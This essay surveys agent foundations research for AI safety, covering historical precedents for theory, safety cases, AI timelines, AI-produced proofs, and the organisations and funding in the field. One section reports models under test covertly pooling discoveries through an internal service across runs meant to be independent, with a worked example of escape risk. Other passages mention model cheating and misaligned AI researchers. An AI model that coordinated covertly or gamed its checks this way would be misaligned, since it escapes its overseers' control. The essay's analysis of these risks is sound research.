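*Is theory good or bad for AI safety?* describes a related danger, the "elegance trap", in which a theorist keeps extending a promising early result long after it has stopped producing new ideas. The essay notes that Paul Dirac and others made great discoveries by following their sense of elegance while their colleagues took years to catch up. It suggests that Dirac and the others might have succeeded sooner if they had tested and explained their ideas better.

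Mateusz Bagiński, also commenting on Altair's essay, thinks nobody knows yet which kind of subject agency is. It might be like computation, where whiteboards and proofs are enough, or like the study of complex systems, where people can prove some neat results but often have to observe and simulate. For example, Max Kleiber found in 1932 that an animal's energy use rises roughly with its mass to the power of 3/4, so an animal 10,000 times heavier uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. Geoffrey West and colleagues already knew this exponent when they derived it in 1997 from a model of how blood vessels branch.

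### Turing, the first reactor and the steam engine

Altair cites Alan Turing's 1936 paper as an example of what he is trying to do, and says Turing wanted to build better computers. Two commenters reply that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics. David Hilbert had asked for a mechanical procedure that could decide whether any statement of logic is provable. To show that there isn't one, Turing had to define what a mechanical procedure is. He based his definition on an imaginary machine that works like a person calculating by hand, who looks at a symbol, writes another, moves along the paper and remembers which step comes next. He also showed that one such machine could imitate all the others. The first electronic computer to run a program from its own memory did so in Manchester in 1948, twelve years after Turing's paper.

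Turing could tell that he was making progress long before then. Hilbert's question had a definite answer, anyone could check the proof, and Alonzo Church had reached the same answer by a different route. Turing could also compare his definition with real people doing sums. This last check helps Altair's critics, because a theory of agents can be compared with people and current AI models in roughly the same way.

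The theory didn't show which calculations would be practical. The anonymous critic makes a similar point about later work on fast algorithms. A method that takes 10³⁰ × *n* steps for a problem of size *n* counts as efficient, because the number of steps grows only in proportion to *n*. But at a billion steps a second, even a problem of size 1 would take about 30 trillion years.

Altair's other main example is nuclear physics, where he says scientists got the first reactions and detonations "(mostly) right on the first try". Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942, four years after fission was discovered. But they had already built more than 20 smaller piles of uranium and graphite that could not sustain a chain reaction, and had used their theory to decide what to measure in them.

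Let *k* be the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out, and each starting neutron leads to a total of

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons.

If each neutron produces *k* new neutrons on average, one starting neutron leads to a total of 10, including itself, when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. As the team added layers to the pile, the neutron count rose, and they could work out which layer would make the reaction sustain itself while they were still safely below that threshold.

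The first reactor shows how theory can help people who must not cross a threshold by accident, although the work relied on experiments too. A safety test that measures only whether a model has done any harm so far can't help in this way, and nobody has found an equivalent of *k* for AI.

The exceptions to that "mostly" also include some large surprises. In September 1944, the first full-scale reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, shut down within a day of reaching high power. It had produced a kind of xenon that absorbs neutrons, and no earlier reactor had run at high enough power for this to matter. Engineers got it working again because they had left room for extra fuel. In 1954, the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo released 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, largely because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium wouldn't take part in the reaction. The fallout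 reached inhabited islands. Both groups understood nuclear physics very well, but each had left out a single reaction.

Steam engines are usually an example for the other side, since they came long before Carnot's theory of 1824. Carnot argued that no engine working between two temperatures can do better than an ideal one, whatever its design. If one did, part of its output could drive the ideal engine backwards and return all the heat to the boiler, and the rest would be free energy forever. With temperatures in kelvin, the largest share of heat that an engine can turn into work is

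1 − T(cold)/T(hot).

For steam at 100°C and a condenser at 20°C, this limit is 1 − 293/373, or 21 per cent. At 200°C it rises to 38 per cent. James Watt's engines had managed only a few per cent, so engineers learned that they had plenty of room to improve and that hotter steam was a promising way to do so.

Carnot could check his argument without building a new engine, because it relied only on the impossibility of perpetual motion. Like many of his contemporaries, he wrongly thought heat was a fluid that engines don't use up. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson corrected this around 1850, and his limit on engine efficiency still held. This is encouraging for people who work with imperfect concepts, although Carnot, unlike Altair, had many working examples of what he was studying.

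### How cryptographers defined secrecy

Cryptography is a better precedent for a theory of systems that don't exist yet, because its theorems cover attackers nobody has encountered yet. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, models its programme on cryptography. Its founders are the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan and the AI safety researcher Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI to start it. By RESI's account, people used to invent a code, wait for someone to break it, and then patch it. Modern cryptography began when researchers defined what it means for a code to be secure.

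In 1949 Claude Shannon published a definition of perfect secrecy, under which seeing the coded message must not change the probability of any possible original. He proved that this requires a secret key at least as long as the message. Sending a one-gigabyte film would take a one-gigabyte key, and that key could be used only once. Anyone who wanted shorter keys therefore had to settle for a weaker kind of secrecy.

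Goldwasser and Silvio Micali found a suitable one in 1982. Their definition can be written as a game. An attacker chooses two messages, someone flips a coin and encrypts one of them, and the attacker has to guess which. The method is secure if, for every attacker with a realistic amount of computing power,

|P(right guess) − 1/2|

shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*², 1/*n*³ and so on as the key length *n* grows.

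Suppose a general uses a public key, which anyone can encrypt with, to send either "attack" or "retreat". If the method always encrypts a word the same way, a spy can encrypt both words and see which result matches the general's message. The spy learns the message without decoding it, so secure public-key encryption has to be partly random. This is not obvious if one thinks of secrecy as stopping people from decoding messages.

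Goldwasser and Micali gave another definition, which requires that a coded message not help an attacker compute anything about the original, and the two definitions turned out to be equivalent. They then proved that anyone who could win the game against their method could also solve a number theory problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Theorists in this field can therefore find many of their mistakes on paper, before anyone uses a method.

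The proofs still depend on their assumptions. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could quickly solve the number theory problems behind many public-key systems. Two years later, Paul Kocher showed that attackers could recover secret keys by measuring how long a computer takes to use them. Kocher's attack didn't contradict any theorem, because the definitions had assumed that attackers see only the messages.

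RESI plans to write similar definitions for AI safety, design systems that meet them, and study whether the guarantees still hold when people combine those systems. It argues that researchers can study systems that don't exist by studying the constraints any such system would have to satisfy. The plan is sensible, but the cryptographers had a big advantage because everyone can agree on whether the spy guessed the right word. It is much harder to say whether an AI system has done what its users intended, so RESI will need a game with an equally clear rule for losing.

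### Safety cases

Safety engineers face the same difficulty. Before a company uses a hazardous system, it may have to write a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that the system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Some AI companies want to adopt the practice. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

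Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, argues that the trouble is scientific. Long, a PhD student among the safety researchers at the University of York, explains that a safety case needs three things:

- a system boundary, which separates the parts the designers are responsible for from the rest of the world;
- an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions under which they say the system is safe;
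- a definition of harm.

The system, its domain and what counts as harm are fairly easy to define for a warehouse robot. The system is the robot, its software and its charger. The domain might be a dry indoor floor with trained staff, and harm means injuring someone or damaging the goods. Long thinks that anyone who tries to define these for a highly capable AI system soon runs into the problems that agent foundations researchers study.

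*Agent-Boundary Uncertainty* (Autio, 2026) discusses an incident in which OpenAI models under test used an internal software service as a message board and pooled their discoveries, although their runs were supposed to be independent. Autio asks where the agent's boundary lay, since the agent could have been the weights, one running copy, a copy with its memory and tools, or the whole group.

The risk can depend heavily on whether runs share what they find. Suppose an escape requires two separate discoveries and each run has a 1 per cent chance of making each one. If 200 runs work independently, the chance that at least one of them makes both discoveries is about 2 per cent. If they share what they find, the chance that the group makes both is about 75 per cent. A safety case that treated each run as a separate system would miss nearly all of that risk.

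The operating conditions are unclear because a capable agent can change them. A warehouse robot can't decide to work outdoors, but an AI agent with internet access can open an account, write a new program or ask a stranger for help. Safety cases also usually cover intended use and exclude deliberate attacks, but a misaligned agent could attack from inside the system boundary. This is the embedded agent problem from the designers' point of view.

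People can count injuries, but they disagree about whether a chatbot harms someone by flattering them or by making a decision they would rather have made themselves. In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli does not expect swift, sustained progress until people agree on what it means for the use of AI to be safe.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) takes a more hopeful view and extends established safety practice to all kinds of AI, including the most powerful models. Developers can make Long's three questions easier to answer by giving a system less freedom. If it has no internet access, forgets everything between tasks and needs a person's approval for every action, its boundary and operating conditions are much clearer. The case for new theory is therefore strongest for systems that act for long periods without supervision, which are the systems companies most want to build.

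Long's argument shows that safety engineers could use a theory of agents, but not that agent foundations can provide one. Demski and Garrabrant describe the problem of an agent that has no fixed boundary but do not solve it. *Embedded agency as a lens on LLM systems* uses their ideas to examine language models and doubts that anyone can give strong assurances about a system not designed to be formally verifiable. Westover (2026) says in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows how to make a compelling safety case for a dangerously capable model, "even in theory".

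A safety case can still give theorists a well-defined job. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes how an AI system might be trained to be honest through debate, and divides the argument into four claims: the system has become good at debating, being good at debating means being mostly honest, the system won't become much less honest in use, and the setting tolerates some errors. Tests could support the first claim. The second needs a theory of the debating game, and an attempt to prove that claim can visibly fail. Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, explains that the UK's AI Security Institute breaks down safety claims this way so that researchers can work on the parts separately and judge solutions by both proofs and experiments.

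### Signs of progress

Past theorists found several ways to check their work before the systems they cared about existed. At least four of them are available to researchers in agent foundations:

1. They can prove that something is impossible. Shannon's and Carnot's results saved people from looking for perfect short keys and perfect engines. The proof that an assistant can't fully help honest users without also helping dishonest ones is similar. Such a proof is only as useful as its assumptions are realistic.
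2. They can look for agreement between independent definitions, as there was for computation and for secrecy. Agreement means less if both definitions start from expected utility, because they may share the same mistake.
3. They can explain a known fact that they didn't build the theory to fit, as Einstein did with Mercury.
4. They can predict something about present-day models.

A correct prediction is good evidence only if people would otherwise have expected something else. Cole Wyeth correctly predicted that language models would do well on data from random programs. In the discussion of Altair's essay, he also mentions Peter Bloem's finding that training on a task of this kind improves a model's predictions of text. But if the theory made Wyeth's result 95 per cent likely, and it was 70 per cent likely anyway because language models are good at so many things, the result favours the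 theory by only 0.95/0.7, or about 1.4 to 1. In the case of Mercury's orbit, if a wrong theory could equally well have given any figure from 0 to 100 arcseconds, it had only a 2 per cent chance of coming within one arcsecond of 43, so a match favours the right theory by about 50 to 1.

In an online dialogue, Alex_Altair and Elizabeth compare agent foundations to chaos theory, which is also closer to mathematics than to most sciences. Chaos theory has a good example of an exact prediction. As someone turns up the heat under a fluid, its motion may repeat every cycle, then every two cycles, then every four, then every eight. In the 1970s Mitchell Feigenbaum found that, in simple equations that behave this way, each doubling needs an increase about 4.669 times smaller than the one before. He argued that the number would be the same for a wide range of systems, whatever they were made of. Albert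 Libchaber and colleagues later heated a small cell of mercury and measured about 4.4.

Altair wants an equally general theory of agents, but nobody has derived a number like Feigenbaum's for them. The experiments that recovered world models from small trained agents are probably the closest thing to Libchaber's test so far.

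## Whether to pursue the theory now

Altair wouldn't be surprised to spend a few more years on a theory of agents before it yields any strong claims. AI powerful enough to need such a theory may arrive sooner. So someone could accept that the theory is possible and would help, and still think researchers should spend the next two years on something else.

### How long researchers may have

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts for advanced AI much earlier in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They roughly define this as AI so capable that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35 to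 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even in the group's boldest forecast, the chance of reaching that speedup by November was less than 4 per cent.

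AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier within a year. In December, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasts that change this much are weak grounds for ending a research programme.

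But recent errors have mostly been underestimates of AI progress. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. The public, AI experts and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) had all expected slower progress. Those who overestimated it were mostly leaders of AI companies, and they were only slightly too optimistic.

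### The case for starting early

Hiring more researchers can shorten the time a theory takes only up to a point. Suppose a theory needs ten years of work that has to happen in order, because each new definition depends on what went wrong with the last one, plus 90 researcher-years of work that people can share. Ten researchers would finish in 10 + 90/10 = 19 years, and a hundred would finish in 10.9. A funder who waits until the theory is urgent would still need more than ten years to get it, however many researchers they hire.

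Few people work on this theory. In a 2025 review of technical AI safety, Arb Research estimated that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on what it calls iterative alignment, which means improving models' behaviour by adjusting their output in training. The review lists assumptions behind iterative alignment, such as that AI progress will be smooth and that models learn concepts much like people's. If one of these assumptions is false, another 50 people working on iterative alignment may add very little.

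Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2017 that MIRI's research was useful because no other group was exploring the same combination of assumptions. To take invented figures, suppose iterative methods have a 60 per cent chance of working, and 50 more people would raise that to 61 per cent. If those people worked on theory instead, and it had a 5 per cent chance of succeeding where iterative methods fail, they would add 0.4 × 0.05, or 2 percentage points, to the overall chance of success. The approach less likely to succeed can therefore be the better choice when everyone else is working on the likelier one. But if the theory had less than a 2.5 per cent chance of succeeding in time, the 50 people would add more by working on iterative methods.

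### Could AI finish what people start?

Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that people can leave the theory for AI systems to finish. Once AI systems can do research, someone has to tell them what to work on. Even a slightly developed agenda can serve as a prompt, and without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what matters. Nesov therefore thinks it makes sense to get as far as possible on topics that would take people decades to make practical, in the years or months before AI takes over the research. He is thinking mainly of agent foundations and decision theory, because other safety research is more likely to produce useful results soon.

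Nikola Jurkovic replied that AI companies would have to want their systems to work on the agenda, so theorists should put more effort into making their case credible to those companies. John Wentworth disagreed, because competing companies sell access to models that are nearly their best, and anyone can use those to work on a neglected problem. Others doubted that this would last. Thane Ruthenis suggested that companies might stop selling a model once it became too useful for hacking, and that a 90-day lead could become enormous if progress accelerated.

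Both sides have been partly right. Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in 2026 as Sequent to automate alignment theory, says that some of the most advanced models won't be widely available for significant periods after development, and that outsiders may need good security to get access. But Resolution's existence shows that researchers can put AI systems to work on a theory agenda without the backing of an AI company's leaders.

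Another commenter objected that the AI researchers would be misaligned. This is a bigger problem for choosing what to prove than for the proofs, which a computer can check. A model that cheats as o3 did might offer a definition of "aligned" that is easy to prove things about but leaves out what matters. Resolution concedes that some mistakes of judgement will be very hard to catch, even if the AI systems aren't scheming.

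The commenter Charbel-Raphaël accepted that half a paper on decision theory is better than none, but thought that short timelines make such work about ten times less useful. Researchers could spend that time on existing models or policy instead, and if today's agent foundations research is misguided, handing it to AI could entrench the mistake. There is useful short-term work to do. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, nearly eliminated one kind of misbehaviour with a modest amount of new training data.

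A tenfold loss matters less than it sounds if timelines are uncertain. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends considering both how likely each timeline is and how much good a given strategy would do if it came true. Suppose someone puts a 70 per cent chance on powerful AI arriving within two years, and accepts that theory would then be worth a tenth as much. Compared with having plenty of time, the theory is worth

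0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.37.

About four-fifths of that value comes from the 30 per cent chance that AI arrives later. At 95 per cent confidence in short timelines, the total falls to about 0.15. Nesov is right that theory keeps some value even if AI arrives soon, but on these figures the case for it depends mainly on the chance of having more time. David Manheim, replying to Nesov, thinks people underrate that chance, because superintelligence could take a long time even after something close to AGI exists. An international pause would also provide more time.

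### What AI can now prove

Nesov wrote before AI could do much original mathematics. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that limits how far the number of primes below *x* can differ from a known formula's estimate.

On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every transformation of a certain kind, in a space with infinitely many dimensions, keeps some smaller space within itself, the way a spinning globe keeps every point of its axis on the axis. An internal Claude model found a transformation of that kind that doesn't.

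AI now also produces mathematics in bulk. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October. About 45 per cent of them came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Three papers, none with Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) call AI "remarkably good at proving theorems", but worry that rushing to put everything into Lean could do lasting damage.

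Resolution has already used this ability on alignment theory. It had AI agents translate into Lean a famous theorem by Heisuke Hironaka about removing singularities, the points where a shape crosses itself or comes to a sharp tip. For example, the curve *y*² = *x*³ + *x*² crosses itself where *x* and *y* are both zero. Substituting *y* = *xt* and dividing by *x*² gives

*t*² = *x* + 1,

which is a smooth curve. The crossing has become two separate points, at *t* = 1 and *t* = −1. Hironaka proved in 1964 that repeated substitutions of roughly this kind can smooth out shapes defined by polynomials in any number of dimensions. Singular learning theory uses his theorem because the best settings of a network's weights can form shapes that cross themselves.

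In *Import AI 478*, Jack Clark (2026) describes how Resolution formalized a published proof in Lean. A researcher worked with agents to write a short plan that people could follow and a 112-page plan that divided the proof into small steps. One agent then directed others that worked out the mathematics, wrote the Lean code and checked progress. The work took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 in computing and produced about 600,000 lines of code. Resolution has since used the result to extend parts of singular learning theory.

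Seven months earlier, in *Clawristotle*, one mathematician and a team of AI agents had formalised a theorem about plasma in ten days for about $6,300. The formalisation was 10,445 lines long and cost about 60 cents a line, compared with about 23 cents for Resolution, whose agents also wrote roughly 80 times as many lines per day. Lines of code are a crude measure, since a wordy proof has more of them. By November, Axiom Math's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* had turned a 7,500-page reference work on geometry into 16 million lines that other people and AI agents can build on.

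In all these cases, people had already worked out what to prove. Riemann's question had been precise for 167 years, and Resolution's agents followed a proof from the 1960s. Agent foundations has some questions that precise, such as whether a given learning algorithm avoids traps, but much of the field is still trying to find definitions of "goal" or "agent" that are worth proving things about.

A proof can also exist before anyone understands it. On 6 December Bhatt and Kollár (2026), in *Resolutions*, released 4.5 million lines of Lean from someone who wished to remain anonymous. The code proves a version of Hironaka's result for number systems in which adding 1 to itself enough times gives zero, and for some related ones. Mathematicians had sought such a proof for decades. The accompanying explanations came from a language model that had read the code, and Bhatt and Kollár had only looked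 at them briefly. They don't say whether a person or an AI found the proof. A proof like this would be a good way to get a guarantee about a safety system, but if the aim is deconfusion, somebody still has to read it and learn from it.

### Does cheap theory favour safety?

In May 2026 Yudhister Kumar argued that alignment has an opportunity because AI is making mathematics easier. He expected AI to be nearly superhuman at mathematics by early 2027, well before it could automate AI research. Between those two points, people's ability to prove things about AI systems would grow faster than the systems' own capabilities. He also thought that theory helps safety more than it helps capabilities, because developers can make a model more capable by trying many things and keeping what works, while safety requires something that works every time.

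Kumar's forecast about mathematics has held up well, but the window may be shorter than he hoped. In May, he relied on forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive around December 2028, which left almost two years. The AI Futures Project now expects one in 2027.

Critics mostly objected that proofs aren't what alignment lacks. One said there are basically no well-defined mathematical problems whose solutions would help much. Another thought AI might become superhuman at proving what people ask it to prove but still be unable to come up with good concepts, which is what alignment needs. Kumar agreed that concepts matter more, but replied that quick proofs help people find them. This seems right, because a theorist who proposes a definition of agency could ask an AI the same afternoon whether the definition counts a rock as an agent.

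Kumar also complained that nobody was building the tools to turn $100 million of computing into mathematics useful for safety. At Resolution's price, that sum would pay for about 740 projects as large as the formalisation of Hironaka's theorem, but probably nobody could name that many theorems about alignment worth a project of that size.

### Have models started to find concepts?

In March 2026, reports from people who had tried using AI for agent foundations were discouraging. A theorist who works with David Lorell, Wentworth's co-author, said that Lorell tried giving problems to language models at least once a day. By this account, the models were useful for finding known results, writing code, and occasionally producing a dense but conceptually simple proof. On anything novel they were almost always useless, producing text that sounded relevant but made no sense.

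Someone later asked whether Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol were any better. One person reported no significant difference but admitted to having become lazy about testing. Another said both models were definitely better at what earlier models already did fairly well, but that it was still unclear whether they were better at the rest.

There are a few more recent signs of change. In the online discussion *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, Levine says that Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems in AI safety while he was writing his survey for mathematicians. He has since published them for others to work on. The Claude model that settled the invariant subspace problem also had to invent a strange new object, which it couldn't have done just by looking things up. But that object is easy to recognise as a success because it answers an old question, while a new definition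 of "goal" might take years to prove useful. None of these examples provides a definition that theorists have adopted.

### When definitions are the bottleneck

Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. If AI speeds up only the proofs, the definitions limit how much faster the whole theory can go. Suppose definitions take up a share *d* of the work and AI makes everything else 20 times as fast. The theory then goes

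1/(*d* + (1 − *d*)/20)

times as fast. If definitions are half the work, that is 1/0.525, or about 1.9. The next table shows how the answer depends on *d*.

| Share of work spent on definitions | Proofs 20 times as fast | Instant proofs | Proofs 20 times and definitions twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 25% | 3.5 | 4 | 6.2 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 75% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
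| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

When finding definitions is half the work, making proofs twenty times faster nearly doubles the overall pace. Making proofs instant would add almost nothing more, but finding definitions twice as fast would nearly double the pace again. Kumar points out that quick proofs help people test definitions, and that help could matter more than the proofs themselves.

A theory that would take 20 years without AI would still take more than ten at 1.9 times the speed. Finishing it in two years with proofs 20 times as fast would require definitions to be only about 5 per cent of the work. That is plausible for singular learning theory, where much of the mathematics already exists, but hard to believe for agent foundations. AI is also speeding up its own development. If METR is right that Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as it used to, a theory progressing 1.9 times as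 fast would slowly fall behind AI development.

The arithmetic suggests that theorists should work on definitions rather than long proofs. Long proofs are getting cheaper every month, and AI may soon produce one for a few thousand dollars that would take a person all of this year. Work on definitions has kept much more of its value, and Nesov also wants people to leave such work behind for AI to use.

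### Could the theory speed up AI?

Wei Dai worries that research on decision theory might advance capabilities faster than safety, and the same concern applies to other theories. One of Kumar's readers pointed out that a full understanding of singular learning theory might lead to better training algorithms.

Theory has contributed little to the development of deep learning over the past 20 years, as another participant in that discussion noted. The main exception they mentioned is muP, a method that lets developers tune training settings on a small model and reuse them on a large one. This record is reassuring, but that may be only because the theory hasn't applied to real networks. Dewey's main doubt about agent foundations was that it wouldn't apply to the systems companies build. A theory that does apply to them will probably make Dai's worry more serious, since predicting what a network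 will learn could help people train it for almost any purpose.

Some researchers answer that their work advances capabilities but advances alignment more. Nate Soares rejects this argument in *A note about differential technological development*, because more of the work in alignment than in capabilities has to be done in sequence. Suppose powerful AI is eight years away and alignment needs ten more years of sequential work. A discovery that saves alignment researchers a great deal of effort, but none of those ten years, leaves them worse off if it also brings powerful AI a year closer. A commenter adds that most of the benefits research might have for alignment are still in the future, so people can easily persuade themselves that their own work is good on balance.

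Resolution publishes its work openly by default but first reviews it for potential misuse. This is a sensible compromise, although reviewers will find it hard to tell which abstract results will lead to better training algorithms.

### Who does the work now

MIRI stopped treating research as its main activity in 2024. It had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that the best remaining hope was to persuade governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI. Its agent foundations researchers left that year, and in August Abram Demski was looking for funding. Altair started a fellowship for newcomers to the field around the same time, and Carnegie Mellon University has since hosted conferences on agent foundations.

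Several of MIRI's former theorists are working together again at Resolution. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Jeremy Gillen lists the members as himself, Demski, Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni. They are working on what concepts are, when one agent can trust another, and better foundations for game theory. Gillen hopes that AI will speed up their research but isn't sure how much it will help. He also worried that by joining they might contribute to work that makes AI more capable, but his best guess is that Resolution will avoid such work.

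Much more money is available now than in the past. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving is the new name of Open Philanthropy, which gave MIRI $3.75 million in 2017. The new grant is about 43 times as large, but it also covers Resolution's work on learning theory and on training AI systems through debate. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence is another new organization where theorists can work.

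Theorists also have a new place to publish. Alignment Journal pays its reviewers, and its editors and advisers include Vanessa Kosoy, Marcus Hutter and Paul Christiano. One of the papers it is reviewing, *Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents*, is about AI systems that approve another system's actions. Suppose a user cares equally about cost and privacy, but one approving system judges actions only by cost and another only by privacy. Neither shares the user's goals, but if each approves only actions it rates at least as good as a safe fallback, any action both approve is at least as good as the fallback for the user too.

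The paper proves when a panel can safely ignore up to *k* objections. Whichever *k* reviewers are removed, the user's utility must still equal a weighted sum of the remaining reviewers' utilities, with no negative weights, plus a term that is never negative for any proposal. The panel of two fails this test for *k* = 1, because removing the privacy reviewer leaves nobody to protect privacy. Developers already use AI systems to check other AI systems, so work like this weakens the objection that theorists are neglecting immediate problems.

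Money is no longer the main limit on the field. Many mathematicians are looking for new work now that AI can prove theorems. One who is moving into AI safety reports in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* that Resolution's learning theory team has stopped taking applications because it received too many. Resolution says the field is short of experienced researchers to lead new teams, and that its own hiring may add to the shortage. Another participant in the discussion thinks even three times all the alignment research of the past two decades would come nowhere near solving the problem, and would rather mathematicians worked on enhancing human intelligence.

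Gillen thinks his team's research, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon. He generally gives higher priority to delaying or stopping the race to build it.
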